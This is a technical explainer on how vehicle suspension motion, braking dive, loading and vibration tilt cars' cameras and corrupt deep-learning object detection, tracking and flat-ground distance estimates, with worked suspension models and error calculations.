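# How suspension motion and vibration affect deep-learning camera perception in automated vehicles

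## Camera perception and the motion of the car body

Camera perception is the part of an automated car, or of a driver-assistance system, that turns camera images into a description of the road and the traffic on it. Deep neural networks, which are programs that learn to recognise objects from large sets of labelled pictures, do most of this work. The cameras are mounted on the car body, which rises, dips and tilts on its suspension whenever the road is uneven or the driver brakes, accelerates or turns. Engineers call this motion vertical dynamics. It affects perception because much of the software treats the camera's height and angle above the road as fixed.

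### What a driving camera system produces

Horgan, Hughes and colleagues (2021), in *Vision-based Driver Assistance Systems*, distinguished the front camera from the four wide-angle cameras that cover the car's surroundings for parking and slow manoeuvres. The front camera typically sits behind the rear-view mirror and serves functions such as lane departure warning and automatic emergency braking. The vast majority of the systems they surveyed were monocular, with one lens and one sensor. A single image contains no direct measurement of depth, so a monocular system has to infer distance.

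The most familiar output of camera perception is the bounding box, a rectangle that a detector draws around each vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist, with a class ("car") and a confidence score. Other outputs are the distance to each object, the track that links the same object from one frame to the next, the position of the lane markings, and the free space, which is the unobstructed road ahead. Planning and control software uses these outputs to determine how the vehicle steers and brakes.

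Systems that locate another vehicle commonly detect it, then track it, then estimate its distance. *The Correlation between Vehicle Vertical Dynamics and Deep Learning-Based Visual Target State Estimation* (Weber and Kanarachos, 2019) describes a typical system of this kind, built at Coventry University. It uses two well-known networks for detection: YOLOv3, which outputs bounding boxes in one fast pass, and Mask R-CNN, which is slower but also marks the pixels that belong to each object.

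The next step, tracking, relies on prediction. A Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a changing quantity from noisy measurements, keeps an estimate of each box's position and size and how fast they are changing, and uses it to predict where the box will be in the next frame. The tracker compares this prediction with the newly detected boxes and assigns the best match to the existing track. Weber and Kanarachos use a filter based on constant velocity, which is reasonable for ordinary traffic at 30 frames per second but much less so when the whole image jumps. Their tracker also gives plausible predictions priority over detections that disagree with them. This maintains the track when the detector misses the car in a frame, but it can also keep the track in the wrong place after a sudden movement.

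In the last step, the software takes the midpoint of the box's bottom edge, which is roughly where the tyres meet the road. The flat-ground assumption treats the road as a plane at a known distance below the camera and a known angle to it, so each image row below the horizon corresponds to one distance.

Small errors in estimated distance can delay a collision warning. *Physics-Grounded Monocular Vehicle Distance Estimation Using Standardized License Plate Typography* (2026) gives 2.4 seconds as the time-to-collision limit of the US regulator NHTSA for activating a forward collision warning. At a closing speed of 15 metres per second, that is a gap of 36 metres. If the distance estimate is 10% too long but the closing speed is right, the estimate reaches 36 metres when the true gap is 32.7 metres, and the warning comes about 0.2 seconds late.

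Some systems do not separate these steps. Monocular 3D detection networks estimate an object's 3D position, size and heading from one image, and bird's-eye-view (BEV) networks merge images from several cameras into one map seen from above. Both still depend on the relation between image and road, but handle part of it inside the network.

### How the body carries the camera

A vehicle can move in six independent ways, three translations and three rotations (*VM-MODNet*, 2021). Driving along the road involves moving forward, moving sideways and turning left or right. The other three motions make up vertical dynamics. In heave the body moves straight up or down, in pitch it tips nose-up or nose-down, and in roll it leans to one side.

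A car's body moves on its suspension even on good roads. *A 2.5D Vehicle Odometry Estimation for Vision Applications* (2021) reports readings from height sensors on a test car's suspension. In a slalom, one side of the car rose as the other fell, as the weight shifted from side to side. When the car pulled away from rest, the rear sank and the front rose, and under braking the front sank and the rear rose.

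A camera's pose is its height and angles relative to the road at a given moment. Software usually relies on stored values for part of the pose, called the extrinsic parameters, which record where the camera sits and which way it points. Body motion does not change the intrinsic parameters, which describe properties of the camera itself, such as focal length and lens distortion. The Coventry system stored the camera's mounting angle with the car at a standstill, so the extrinsic parameters stopped matching the pose as soon as the body moved.

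In *Predicting Road Surface Anomalies by Visual Tracking of a Preceding Vehicle*, Jahoda and Čech (2025) drove two instrumented cars at about 20 km/h over speed bumps 6 centimetres high with 7-degree ramps. When a car's front wheels climb a bump, the nose rises and the camera points higher. Everything in the image moves down, including the horizon level, the row at which a flat road would vanish. When the rear wheels climb, the nose dips and the image moves up. The body may then rock briefly on its springs before it settles.

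By a rough calculation, raising the front axle by 6 centimetres on a car with 2.6 metres between its axles would tip a rigid body by about 1.3 degrees. Jahoda and Čech's camera had a focal length of 1,066 pixels (the factor that converts angles into distances in the image), so this tilt would shift its image by about 25 pixels. Heave has a much smaller effect on distant objects. If the camera rose by 6 centimetres, a car 20 metres ahead would shift by only about 3 pixels in the image. Springs, dampers and tyres can reduce these shifts by absorbing part of the movement, or increase them by making the body overshoot.

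This is consistent with Jahoda and Čech treating pitch as the dominant disturbance and the camera's translation as unimportant. But the vehicle their system observed was some way ahead. The same 6 centimetres of heave moves an object 3 metres from the lens by about 21 pixels in the image, so their simplification would be wrong for a parking camera.

### How researchers score detection

The basic measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. It runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match.

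A car 1.7 metres wide and 1.4 metres tall, 30 metres in front of the camera just described, fills a box in the image about 60 pixels wide and 50 tall, an area of 3,000 pixels. If a copy of the box is moved down by 10 pixels, the two boxes share 60 × 40 = 2,400 pixels and together cover 3,000 + 3,000 − 2,400 = 3,600, so the IoU is 0.67. If the copy is moved down by 25 pixels, the shift from the speed bump, the IoU is 1,500 / 4,500, or 0.33.

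At 20 km/h a wheel takes about 0.09 seconds to cover the length of the ramp, so the bump would spread the 25-pixel shift over two to three frames at 30 frames per second. The rigid-body sketch therefore gives a jump of around 10 pixels per frame, and this is the jump a tracker has to handle.

To score a detector, researchers compare its boxes with boxes that people have drawn or checked. A detection is a true positive (TP) if its class is right and its IoU with the reference box passes some threshold. A box with no matching object is a false positive (FP), and an object with no matching box is a false negative (FN). Two ratios follow:

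$$\text{precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

If a scene contains 10 cars and the detector draws 9 boxes, 8 of them correct, precision is 8/9 (0.89) and recall is 8/10 (0.80).

Precision and recall both depend on how confident a detection must be before it counts. With a lower cut-off, the detector finds more objects but also raises more false alarms, so recall goes up and precision tends to go down. Average precision (AP) averages precision over the whole range of recall, which amounts to the area under the precision-recall curve. An AP score means little without its IoU threshold. *V2X-ViT* (2022), for instance, labels its scores "AP@IoU=0.7", and the same detector would score higher at 0.5.

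The difference between 2D and 3D AP matters a great deal for a moving camera. 2D AP is based on the overlap of rectangles in the image, while 3D AP is based on the overlap of cuboids in space, measured by volume instead of area. Suppose a system places a 4-metre-long car 3 metres too far away, a 10% error at 30 metres, and gets everything else right. Along the direction of travel, the true and estimated cuboids share 1 metre and together cover 7, so the 3D IoU is 0.14. At a threshold of 0.7, or even 0.5, this counts as both a miss and a false alarm, even though the rectangle in the image may be perfect.

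### Two ways in which motion does harm

Camera motion changes where things appear in the image, and it changes how sharp and undistorted they are.

Motion of the car body can shift the camera image without blurring it. The detector is then likely to draw its box in the right place on the shifted image, but errors arise later, when software relates the box to the road or to the previous frame. *An Evaluation of Monocular Image Stabilization Algorithms for Automotive Applications* (Bombini, Cerri and colleagues, 2006) describes this as a calibration problem, because the parameters that pedestrian, obstacle and lane detectors use to place image features in the world keep changing as the camera oscillates. *Physics-Grounded Monocular Vehicle Distance Estimation Using Standardized License Plate Typography* cites work by Liu and colleagues that found distance errors above 10% even at moderate pitch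 angles.

Jahoda and Čech offer direct evidence from a moving car, though for a narrower task. Their software watches the vehicle ahead for sudden vertical movement that indicates a pothole or bump. In one test, the camera car crossed speed bumps while the vehicle ahead drove on a smooth surface. The camera's own pitching produced false alarms. Estimating the pitch from the image and subtracting it reduced them, especially when the rotation was stronger. The cars, bumps and suspension were real, so the image displacement is representative of ordinary driving at similar speeds. The experiment did not test how often such displacement would cause an emergency-braking system to make errors.

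Loss of sharpness can also affect the detector. If a camera turns during the exposure, edges smear. Many sensors also read the image row by row, so movement between the first row and the last distorts shapes. *Vehicle Kinematics-Based Image Augmentation against Motion Blur for Object Detectors* (2023) describes severe blur at high speed in poor light as a potential threat to detectors, and adds that methods for training them against it had paid little attention to how the vehicle moves. Wang, Yao and Shi list blur and difficult exposure as two critical scenarios for camera-based driving. These concerns are not specific to the suspension. *MIPD* (2024), a driving dataset that includes vibration measurements, comes closer by identifying speed bumps and potholes as places where strong vibration may disturb camera images and laser scans, and so compromise detection.

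Knowing the camera's exact angle would in principle make it possible to correct the position of a displaced object, but it would not remove blur.

### Where the question came from

Perception research has often assumed a level car on a flat road. The method in *Real time vehicle distance estimation using single view geometry* (2020), for example, is meant for flat road surfaces and initialises the camera only once, which the paper justifies by noting that autonomous driving was then limited to highways. Studies of why detectors fail have tended to focus on factors other than the car's motion. *Identification and Explanation of Challenging Conditions for Camera-Based Object Detection* repeats a list of the main issues, which are illumination, clutter, object position and occlusion. Weather is another common focus, and the review of earlier work in *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous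 Vehicles* (2026) still concentrates on fog, rain, snow and lighting.

The Coventry work started from reports that potholes and bumps were a source of autopilot disengagements, the moments when automated driving switches off. Public field trials had highlighted the problem, according to Weber's master's thesis, *Performance validation of artificial intelligence-based vehicle vision systems* (2020). Weber and his supervisor, Kanarachos, fitted a Ford Fiesta with a camera, a laser scanner and motion sensors, recorded drives around the city, and published the recordings as a dataset in *CUPAC* (Weber and Kanarachos, 2019). They then simulated a car following another over bumps of several heights at several speeds, and tracking and distance estimation both got worse. They wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, this was the first study of how vertical dynamics affect vehicle detection, tracking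 and distance estimation.

That claim is somewhat too broad, because engineers had known for two decades that a pitching camera upsets vehicle tracking. *Robust car tracking using Kalman filtering and Bayesian templates*, by Dellaert and Thorpe at Carnegie Mellon University, describes a 1997 demonstration as recent. They noted that small changes in camera pitch become large displacements of the tracked cars, so they had their Kalman filter estimate the pitch. In *Obstacle Detection with Stereo Vision for Off-Road Vehicle Navigation*, Broggi, Caraffi and colleagues used a pair of cameras to estimate the pitch oscillation caused by the vehicle's movement. Bombini and colleagues later plotted the distance error that results from ignoring a change in pitch, and tested three stabilisers on recordings that included a gravel road and a bump on an urban road. Weber and Kanarachos themselves acknowledge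 methods that compensate for small pitch variations. The gap they identify is for large and rapid motion, which is a narrower and more defensible claim.

The word "detection" is also too broad for what the simulated bump runs tested. Weber and Kanarachos checked their two networks on a flat reference scene, where precision and recall stayed above 90%. In the bump runs, they fed the true bounding boxes into the tracker instead of a detector's output, to isolate the later stages. This is a sensible way to study a tracker, but those runs cannot show whether a neural network misses more cars while the body is pitching.

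Later research supports the premise that vertical motion deserves attention, though most of it has other aims. In *A VibV Dataset Integrating Vibration and Vision for Enhanced Safety*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded vibration and video together over rumble strips and speed bumps, in 39 experiments with 22,677 frames, but they want to use the vibration signal to improve detection, not to measure how much a bump degrades it. *DyRoNet* (2024) compares detection accuracy across states of motion and finds it best when the car is stopped, worse when it drives straight and worst when it turns. This comparison covers only horizontal movement, so it provides little information about the suspension. The Coventry study's method still looks new because it combines a simulation checked against a real car with systematic variation of bump height and speed, and follows the effect through to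 the tracker and the distance estimate.

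## How the road and the suspension move the camera

Weber and Kanarachos varied bump height and speed in a simulation, which requires a model of what lies between the road and the camera. The standard model is small enough to work through by hand.

### The quarter-car model

The quarter-car model covers one corner of the car. A body mass $m_s$ rests on a spring of stiffness $k_s$ and a damper of strength $c$, which resists movement in proportion to its speed. Below them is the wheel, with mass $m_u$, and below that the tyre, which acts as a second, much stiffer spring $k_t$. The road height under the tyre, $y$, changes as the car drives along. If $x_s$ and $x_u$ are the heights of body and wheel, measured from where each rests on a level road, then

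$$m_s\ddot{x}_s = -k_s(x_s-x_u)-c(\dot{x}_s-\dot{x}_u)$$

$$m_u\ddot{x}_u = k_s(x_s-x_u)+c(\dot{x}_s-\dot{x}_u)+k_t(y-x_u)$$

The dots stand for rates of change, so $\dot{x}_s$ is the body's vertical speed and $\ddot{x}_s$ its acceleration. The road appears only in the second equation, so it moves the body and the camera only by moving the wheel first.

Take 300 kg of body, a 20 kN/m spring, a 40 kg wheel and a 180 kN/m tyre. Ribeiro and Cunha (2026), in *Scenario-driven optimization of passive vehicle suspensions*, use similar values for a light vehicle (250 kg, 40 kg and 200 kN/m). Each mass has a natural frequency, the rate at which it swings on its springs after a push:

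$$f_{\text{body}}=\frac{1}{2\pi}\sqrt{\frac{20{,}000}{300}}\approx 1.3\text{ Hz},\qquad f_{\text{wheel}}=\frac{1}{2\pi}\sqrt{\frac{20{,}000+180{,}000}{40}}\approx 11\text{ Hz}$$

The body sways slowly, about once every 0.77 seconds, while the wheel can hop eleven times a second. (These formulas treat the other mass as fixed. Letting the tyre flex brings the body down to about 1.2 Hz.)

The damper determines how long the swaying lasts. Engineers express its strength as a damping ratio, $\zeta = c/(2\sqrt{k_s m_s})$, where 1 means the body returns to rest without overshooting. A ratio of 0.3 corresponds here to a damper of about 1,470 N·s/m. The sway then shrinks to 5% of its initial size in 1.2 seconds, which is within the 1 to 1.5 seconds that Ribeiro and Cunha give as typical for passenger vehicles. At 30 frames per second, one bump therefore disturbs about 35 to 45 images.

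The suspension also filters the motion that the road passes to the body. If the wheel follows the surface, the body moves as far as the road does over very slow undulations, and almost twice as far at 1.3 Hz. Above about 1.8 Hz it moves less than the road, and at 4 Hz only about a quarter as far.

Designers often make dampers resist extension two to three times as strongly as compression. Ribeiro and Cunha set out to explain this rule of thumb and found that equal damping is often sufficient under moderate excitation, but that the asymmetry becomes necessary under severe conditions. Unequal damping makes the camera rise and fall differently, which the rough calculations below ignore.

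### Adding pitch

One corner can only go up and down. The half-car model joins a front and a rear suspension with a rigid body, which can also pitch. Salvi, Coleman and colleagues (2022), in *Stabilization of vertical motion of a vehicle on bumpy terrain*, use a simple version without separate wheel masses. With $z$ for the height of the centre of mass, $\theta$ for nose-up pitch, and $L_1$ and $L_2$ for the distances from the centre of mass to the front and rear axles,

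$$m\ddot{z}=F_1+F_2,\qquad I\ddot{\theta}=L_1F_1-L_2F_2$$

where each axle pushes the body with a force

$$F_i=k_i(y_i-z_i)+c_i(\dot{y}_i-\dot{z}_i),\qquad z_1=z+L_1\theta,\quad z_2=z-L_2\theta$$

$I$ is the body's resistance to being turned. (Salvi and colleagues print cosines in the last two relations, but pitch requires sines, which for small angles reduce to $\theta$ itself.)

Four of the corners above make a 1,200 kg body. If the axles are 1.25 metres either side of its centre and its pitch moment of inertia $I$ is 1,875 kg·m², pitch has the same 1.3 Hz frequency as heave, and the two ends of the car bounce independently. The pitch frequency would be higher if the same mass were concentrated closer to the centre.

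*Fault identification of the vehicle suspension system based on binocular vision* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses a full-car model, which adds roll, and reports natural frequencies of 1.16 Hz for heave, 1.29 Hz for roll, 3.10 Hz for pitch and 14 to 15 Hz for the wheels. The heave and roll values are ordinary, but the pitch value looks high and is a doubtful guide to how fast a camera pitches. With that car's springs and 2.46-metre wheelbase, a pitch frequency of 3.10 Hz would require nearly all the mass to sit within about 0.6 metres of the centre. The listed tyre stiffness of 23.2 kN/m looks like a misprint, since it would put the wheel frequency near 5 Hz.

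Larger vehicles oscillate more slowly on their suspension. *Deep Learning-Based Prediction of Suspension Dynamics Performance in Multi-Axle Vehicles* (Lin and Lin, 2024) extends the half-car model to any number of axles and applies it to a four-axle combat vehicle with a 20-tonne body. The paper's values give natural frequencies of roughly 0.8 Hz for the body and 7 Hz for the axles.

### One bump, step by step

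If the front wheels are on a bump 0.10 metres high while the rear wheels are on the flat, a rigid car with a 2.5-metre wheelbase tips nose-up by 0.10/2.5 = 0.04 radians, or 2.3 degrees. For the camera with a 1,066-pixel focal length described earlier, that moves the image by about 43 pixels.

Every camera on the body turns through the same angle, but those farther forward rise more. A camera behind the windscreen, 0.9 metres behind the front axle, rises 6 centimetres, while one in the bumper, 0.8 metres ahead of the axle, rises 13 centimetres.

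Now let the car drive over the bump at 20 km/h, or 5.6 metres per second, and let the bump be 1 metre long with a smooth, rounded profile. The bump's length and the car's speed set the duration of the push, here 0.18 seconds. The wheelbase and the speed set the delay before the rear wheels get the same push, here 0.45 seconds. Using the 1,200 kg car, a damping ratio of 0.3 and wheels that follow the road exactly, the sequence goes roughly like this:

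1. From 0 to 0.18 seconds, the front wheels cross the bump. They compress the springs, and the nose rises, with a lag. It peaks at about 7 centimetres just as the wheels come off the far side, and the camera then points about 1.7 degrees too high.
2. From 0.18 to 0.45 seconds, all four wheels are on flat road. The nose drops back and passes its resting height.
3. From 0.45 to 0.63 seconds, the rear wheels cross. The tail rises while the nose is still low, and the two effects add up to a nose-down pitch of about 2.2 degrees.
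4. The body then rocks on its springs for another second or so.

The second swing is larger than the first, which the rigid-car calculation would not have predicted. The camera goes from one extreme to the other in under half a second, shifting the image by about 70 pixels. Much of this shift happens after the front wheels are back on smooth road.

Wei and colleagues measured a similar motion in a real car. They fixed a stereo camera to the middle of the body, added a motion sensor, and drove over a rectangular bump 70 millimetres high at 5, 10 and 20 km/h while the camera filmed marker posts. The body at the camera rose about 35 millimetres as each axle crossed the bump. This is half the bump's height, as expected from the geometry for a point midway between the axles.

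The recordings also show how heave and pitch combine in the image. When the front wheels are raised, the camera rises and tips upward, and both movements shift a marker in the same direction. When the rear wheels are raised, the camera rises but tips downward, so the two shifts oppose each other. Pitch has a much larger effect than heave. At the starting distance of 10 metres from the markers, raising one end of a 2.46-metre wheelbase by 70 millimetres shifts the view by about 28 centimetres through pitch and 3.5 centimetres through heave. The recordings do not show how the body settles afterwards, because the test road was so short that the driver had to brake hard as soon as the rear wheels left the bump.

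### Why speed does not simply make it worse

Driving faster shortens the push, and a heavy body on a soft spring has less time to respond. For the smooth 1-metre bump and the one-corner model, again with a wheel that follows the road exactly, the arithmetic gives:

| Speed | Time on the bump | Peak rise of the body, as a share of bump height |
|---|---|---|
| 5 km/h | 0.72 s | 1.3 |
| 20 km/h | 0.18 s | 0.7 |
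| 72 km/h | 0.05 s | 0.2 |

At walking pace, a bump pushes the car's body for about as long as one natural sway, and the body overshoots. At 72 km/h, the wheel has gone up and down before the body has moved far. The jolt still gets harsher with speed because the damper passes on more force when the wheel moves faster, so acceleration can rise while displacement falls. Displacement, and above all pitch, determines where objects appear in the camera image, so an accelerometer reading is a poor substitute for measuring it.

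Wheelbase also affects pitch, because the rear wheels hit a bump after the front wheels and the delay depends on speed. At 20 km/h, the rear wheels hit the bump while the front of the car is low, which increases the pitch. At about 12 km/h, the delay lasts one full oscillation of the body, so the front is rising again as the rear rises, and some of the pitch cancels. At 72 km/h, the delay is only an eighth of a second, so both ends rise almost together and much of the pitch becomes heave, the vertical motion of the whole body.

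Experimental evidence on the effect of speed is limited, and the results do not all agree. Salvi and colleagues drove a one-tenth-scale car over a bump at 0.1 to 1 metre per second. Below about 0.6 metres per second, slowing down further hardly reduced the peak acceleration. Those speeds do not translate directly to a full-size car, but the levelling-off makes sense because the body of a slow enough car follows the bump. Wei and colleagues report that the peaks in their camera signal grew as speed rose from 5 to 20 km/h, whereas the one-corner model predicts the opposite for a short bump. The disagreement might arise because the signal mixes heave with pitch, or because the model leaves out friction, tyre flex or the bump's sharp edges. The table above is therefore not a reliable basis for predicting the pitch of a particular car.

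The table is still useful for judging studies that leave out the suspension. *Towards Increasing the Robustness of Predictive Steering-Control Autonomous Navigation Systems* (2023) converts measured pothole depths into dash-camera angles by treating a Toyota Corolla as a rigid body. That is reasonable at very low speed, but at 50 km/h a wheel crosses a half-metre pothole in 0.036 seconds. Even if the wheel reaches the bottom, the one-corner model moves the body by only about 15% of the depth, so the calculated angles are probably several times too large at that speed. Jahoda and Čech also left the suspension out of their method, but they acknowledged it, noting that body motion is not proportional to the height or depth of the irregularity and defending the simplification for low-speed urban traffic.

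### Ordinary road roughness

Most of the time there is no single bump, only an uneven surface. The international standard ISO 8608 sorts surfaces into classes A to H by their power spectral density, a measure of how much height variation the road contains at each wavelength. For a spatial frequency $n$, in cycles per metre,

$$G_d(n)=G_d(n_0)\left(\frac{n}{n_0}\right)^{-2},\qquad n_0=0.1\ \text{cycles per metre}$$

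Long waves are therefore much higher than short ones. Each class has four times the density of the one before, which doubles the typical height. The first three columns below follow Ribeiro and Cunha. The last column gives a rough calculation of the typical (root-mean-square) pitch of a rigid car with a 2.5-metre wheelbase whose wheels follow the surface exactly.

| Class | $G_d(n_0)$, in 10⁻⁶ m³ | Surface | Typical pitch |
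|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 | Runways, superhighways | 0.06° |
| B | 64 | Normal pavement | 0.12° |
| C | 256 | Damaged pavement, unpaved roads | 0.25° |
| D | 1,024 | Rough unpaved roads | 0.5° |
| E | 4,096 | Enduro tracks | 1.0° |

Classes F to H cover off-road ground and simulation. Comparing roughness values across papers requires checking the reference scale, which can differ. *System and source identification from operational vehicle responses* (2017) gives class C a value of 16 × 10⁻⁶ m³ because it measures spatial frequency in radians per metre and takes its reference value at 1 radian per metre. This is the same road as class C in the table, although the value looks like class A.

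On normal pavement, roughness alone moves the image by two or three pixels, while a bump moves it by dozens. At speed, the suspension should reduce the movement from roughness. For a given height, road waves 5 metres long, twice the wheelbase, tilt a car the most, but at 20 metres per second they arrive at 4 Hz, too fast for the body to follow them much. The suspension amplifies 15-metre waves, which arrive near 1.3 Hz, but these mostly lift the car instead of tilting it.

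These models fail on bad roads. Ribeiro and Cunha simulated a light vehicle at 40 metres per second (144 km/h) and found that its tyres kept contact on class B roads, reached the limit of contact on class C and repeatedly left the ground on class D. *Mind the ground* (2019) is one of the few sources of measured angles on very rough ground, though its vehicle is an off-road rover. The paper reports a typical pitch of 1.62 degrees and a maximum of 4.46 degrees on ploughed farmland.

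Jahoda and Čech found 157 clear cases of an ordinary car hitting something worse than background roughness in about 15 hours of driving, most of them in rush-hour city traffic. They counted only places where a car ahead visibly hit the same obstacle, so the true rate must be higher than ten an hour.

### Load, ride height and wear

Some changes last for a whole journey or for years. A 100 kg load over the rear axle of the example car compresses its rear springs (40 kN/m for the pair) by about 25 millimetres. This tips the nose up by 0.6 degrees, which shifts the image by about 10 pixels. The shift is smaller than the one a bump causes, but it lasts as long as the load is in the car rather than about a second.

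Pilkington, which makes replacement windscreens that carry cameras, lists other causes in *Pitch angle and vehicle load*. They include fuel level, tyre pressure, shock absorbers, the height of the glue bead under the glass and a camera that does not sit properly in its bracket. Pilkington describes the last of these as a frequent fault.

*A 2.5D Vehicle Odometry Estimation for Vision Applications* compares camera poses before and after a correction based on suspension height sensors. In one scene, the correction turned the front camera by 1.4 degrees and the rear camera by 1.6 degrees. It also lowered the front camera by 11 millimetres, from 603 to 592, and raised the rear camera by 7 millimetres. Over a car about 4 metres long, these height changes correspond to a tilt of about a quarter of a degree, which is hard to reconcile with the larger angles. The experimenters had no independent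 measurement of the suspension, so the smaller figure is as believable as the larger ones.

*A 2.5D Vehicle Odometry Estimation for Vision Applications* also notes that if a workshop calibrates the cameras while the car is heavily loaded, the extrinsic parameters will include the effect of the load and will be wrong once the car is unloaded.

Owners who modify their suspension make larger changes. A levelling kit typically raises the front of a pickup truck, which is built to sit slightly higher at the rear. Raising the front by 2 inches on a 3.7-metre wheelbase tilts the camera up by about 0.8 degrees. A 6-inch lift at both ends raises the camera by 15 centimetres but doesn't change its angle, so a larger lift does not necessarily cause more pitch error.

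SEMA, the American aftermarket trade body, has tested suspension kits and advises in SEMA News (2024) that any change in tyre diameter, ride height or rake (the body's resting pitch) could require recalibration. *Calibration of advanced driver-assistance systems (ADASs) on modified vehicles*, a literature review for New Zealand's transport agency, NZTA, found that changing the ride height alters how driver-assistance systems perform. The most systematic work is *Effect of Aftermarket Suspension Modifications on ADAS Functionality of Five Light Vehicles*, which tested four pickups and a sport-utility vehicle in six procedures with lowering, levelling and lift kits. Tests like these assess whole warning and braking functions, some of which involve radar, so they are indirect evidence about camera angle.

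Carmakers account for the suspension's effect on the camera in their workshop manuals. Tesla's *Camera* (2026), a procedure for checking the forward camera's pitch, is written for cars with factory suspension parts and specifies a ride-height setting.

Wear changes how the body moves as well as where it rests. Wei and colleagues simulated faults at one rear wheel and reproduced them on the test car. A softer spring, a weaker damper and a softer tyre each lowered the natural frequencies of heave and pitch. Halving the stiffness of one spring cut the pitch frequency by 0.25 Hz. The weak damper is probably the worst of the three for a camera. If all four dampers in the example car lost half their strength, the rocking after a bump would last twice as long, about 2.4 seconds.

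### Braking

Braking tilts the car forward for as long as the driver holds the pedal. In the example car, whose centre of mass is 0.55 metres above the road, braking at half the acceleration of gravity shifts about 1,300 newtons from the rear axle to the front. The front springs compress by 32 millimetres and the rear springs extend by the same amount, which pitches the car nose-down by 1.5 degrees. Many suspensions have linkages that resist this dive, so 1.5 degrees is closer to an upper estimate.

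*Quantifying the Change in Ride Height Due to Braking* (2006) states that no earlier data on the effect were known, and reports tests for collision investigators who needed to know how far a bumper dips. Lin and Lin cite earlier work which found that pitching depends more on the driver's behaviour than on the vehicle. If so, a test programme that uses only bumps misses a large share of the camera's pitching, including the pitching when the car brakes for something.

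### Vibration at the mount, and truck cabs

Faster motion comes from wheel hop, the engine and the camera's own bracket. A wheel hopping at 11 Hz completes a cycle in fewer than three frames of 30-frame-per-second video, so consecutive frames can be taken near opposite extremes of the motion. A four-cylinder engine idling at 800 revolutions per minute fires about 27 times a second, which is too fast for the same camera to follow.

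If one end of a 10-centimetre camera housing moves only 0.1 millimetres relative to the other, the camera turns by 0.001 radians, which shifts the image by about one pixel. Quarter-car and half-car models cannot predict this rotation because they treat the body as rigid and leave out the camera bracket.

Measurements at the camera mount would fill the gap, but they are hard to find. *MIPD*, for instance, has its vibration sensors at the four doors and its camera on the roof. Wei and colleagues placed a motion sensor at the camera, but they were interested in the vehicle body's movement and analysed only 0.5 to 30 Hz, which excludes much of the vibration that an engine or a loose bracket would add.

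A heavy truck's cab rides on its own springs above the chassis, so a camera on the cab can pitch while the chassis stays level. *Estimation of Relative Motion between Non-Rigid Bodies on a Semi-Truck* (2024), an Auburn University thesis, describes the resulting offset between where an obstacle appears from the cab and where it is relative to the chassis. Its method used satellite positioning and motion sensors on real drives to estimate the chassis angles to within 0.5 degrees, provided that the equipment on the cab was of high quality. This is the error left after correction, and the cab's own movement may be larger. At a distance of 50 metres, an error of half a degree corresponds to 0.44 metres of height.

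The self-driving truck company TuSimple patented a more direct method, which measures the height of the cab's rear above the chassis and computes separate corrections for the roof and hood sensors (Camyre, Li and colleagues, 2020, *Techniques to compensate for movement of sensors in a vehicle*).

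## How a change in camera angle becomes a distance error

Over the example bump, the camera swung from 1.7 degrees nose-up to 2.2 degrees nose-down in under half a second. The resulting distance error depends on how the software converts a row of the image into a distance along the road.

### Distance from the point where the tyres meet the road

Put a camera at height $H$ above a flat road and point it level. A car stands at distance $Z$, and its tyres meet the road at a point that appears $y$ pixels below the horizon level. The line of sight to that point drops $H$ metres over $Z$ metres of road. Inside the camera, the same line drops $y$ pixels over the focal length $f$. The two triangles have the same shape, so $y/f = H/Z$ and

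$$Z=\frac{fH}{y}$$

This formula assumes that the ground is flat. Stein, Mano and Shashua built a single-camera adaptive cruise control system and worked out how its geometry limits the accuracy of its distance and closing-speed estimates (*Vision-based ACC with a single camera*, 2003). Stein, Ferencz and Avni restated the method in a patent application for the camera company Mobileye (*Estimating distance to an object using a sequence of images*, 2007).

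Few cameras point exactly level, so it is easier to work with the angle $a$ between the horizon and the line of sight to the contact point:

$$Z=\frac{H}{\tan a}$$

The software calculates $a$ by adding the camera's stored downward tilt to the angle it reads from the image. If the body has pitched since that tilt was stored, $a$ is wrong.

If a camera is 1.4 metres above the road and a car is 30 metres ahead, the angle $a$ is 2.7 degrees. With the 1,066-pixel focal length used earlier, the contact point is only 50 rows below the horizon, so those 50 rows cover every distance from 30 metres to infinity.

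### What half a degree costs

If the body tips nose-up by a small angle $d$ and the software does not correct for it, the contact point appears lower in the image and the calculated distance, $H/\tan(a+d)$, is too short. If the body tips nose-down, the calculated distance is $H/\tan(a-d)$, which is too long. With a tilt of half a degree, the software places the car at 25.3 metres (nose-up) or 36.9 metres (nose-down) when it is actually 30 metres away.

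Differentiating the formula shows how the error grows:

$$\left|\frac{dZ}{da}\right|=\frac{H}{\sin^2 a}=\frac{Z^2+H^2}{H}\approx\frac{Z^2}{H},\qquad\text{so}\qquad |\Delta Z|\approx\frac{Z^2 d}{H}$$

with $d$ in radians. In the example this gives 5.6 metres, which lies between the two exact errors of 4.7 and 6.9. The error grows with the square of the distance. At 10 metres, half a degree costs about 0.6 metres, but a car at 60 metres appears at 44 or at 96.

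The approximation does not show that nose-down pitch causes a larger distance error than nose-up pitch of the same angle. This matters because nose-down pitch makes the system overestimate distance, which delays a collision warning, while an underestimate brings the warning forward.

Applying the exact formula to the body motions from the previous section gives the following distances for a car that is really 30 metres ahead.

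| Cause | Pitch | Calculated distance |
|---|---|---|
| Normal pavement, typical roughness | 0.12° either way | 28.7 or 31.4 m |
| 100 kg over the rear axle | 0.6° nose-up | 24.5 m |
| Braking at half the acceleration of gravity | 1.5° nose-down | 68 m |
| 10 cm bump, first swing | 1.7° nose-up | 18 m |
| 10 cm bump, second swing | 2.2° nose-down | 170 m |

These distances assume a system that never corrects its stored angle, so they are an upper limit for a system that estimates its pitch as it drives. The pitch angles are also rough calculations. The braking row is still worrying, because a car usually brakes for something in front of it, and the dive then makes that object look more than twice as far away. If anti-dive linkages halve the dive, the calculated distance is still 42 metres.

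Past a certain angle, the formula gives no valid distance. If the nose dips by more than 2.7 degrees, the contact point of the car at 30 metres appears above the row where the software places the horizon. There, $a-d$ is negative, and no finite distance on a flat road fits. The critical angle is smaller for cars farther away. At the bottom of the 2.2-degree swing, the formula fails for every car more than about 36 metres away.

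Mounting height also affects the error, because $H$ is in the denominator. If a camera is mounted in the grille, 0.6 metres above the road, a half-degree change in its angle can make an object 30 metres away appear to be 21 or 53 metres away, depending on the direction of the change. For a truck camera mounted at 2.5 metres, the estimates are 27 and 34 metres.

### Height errors and bumps in the road ahead

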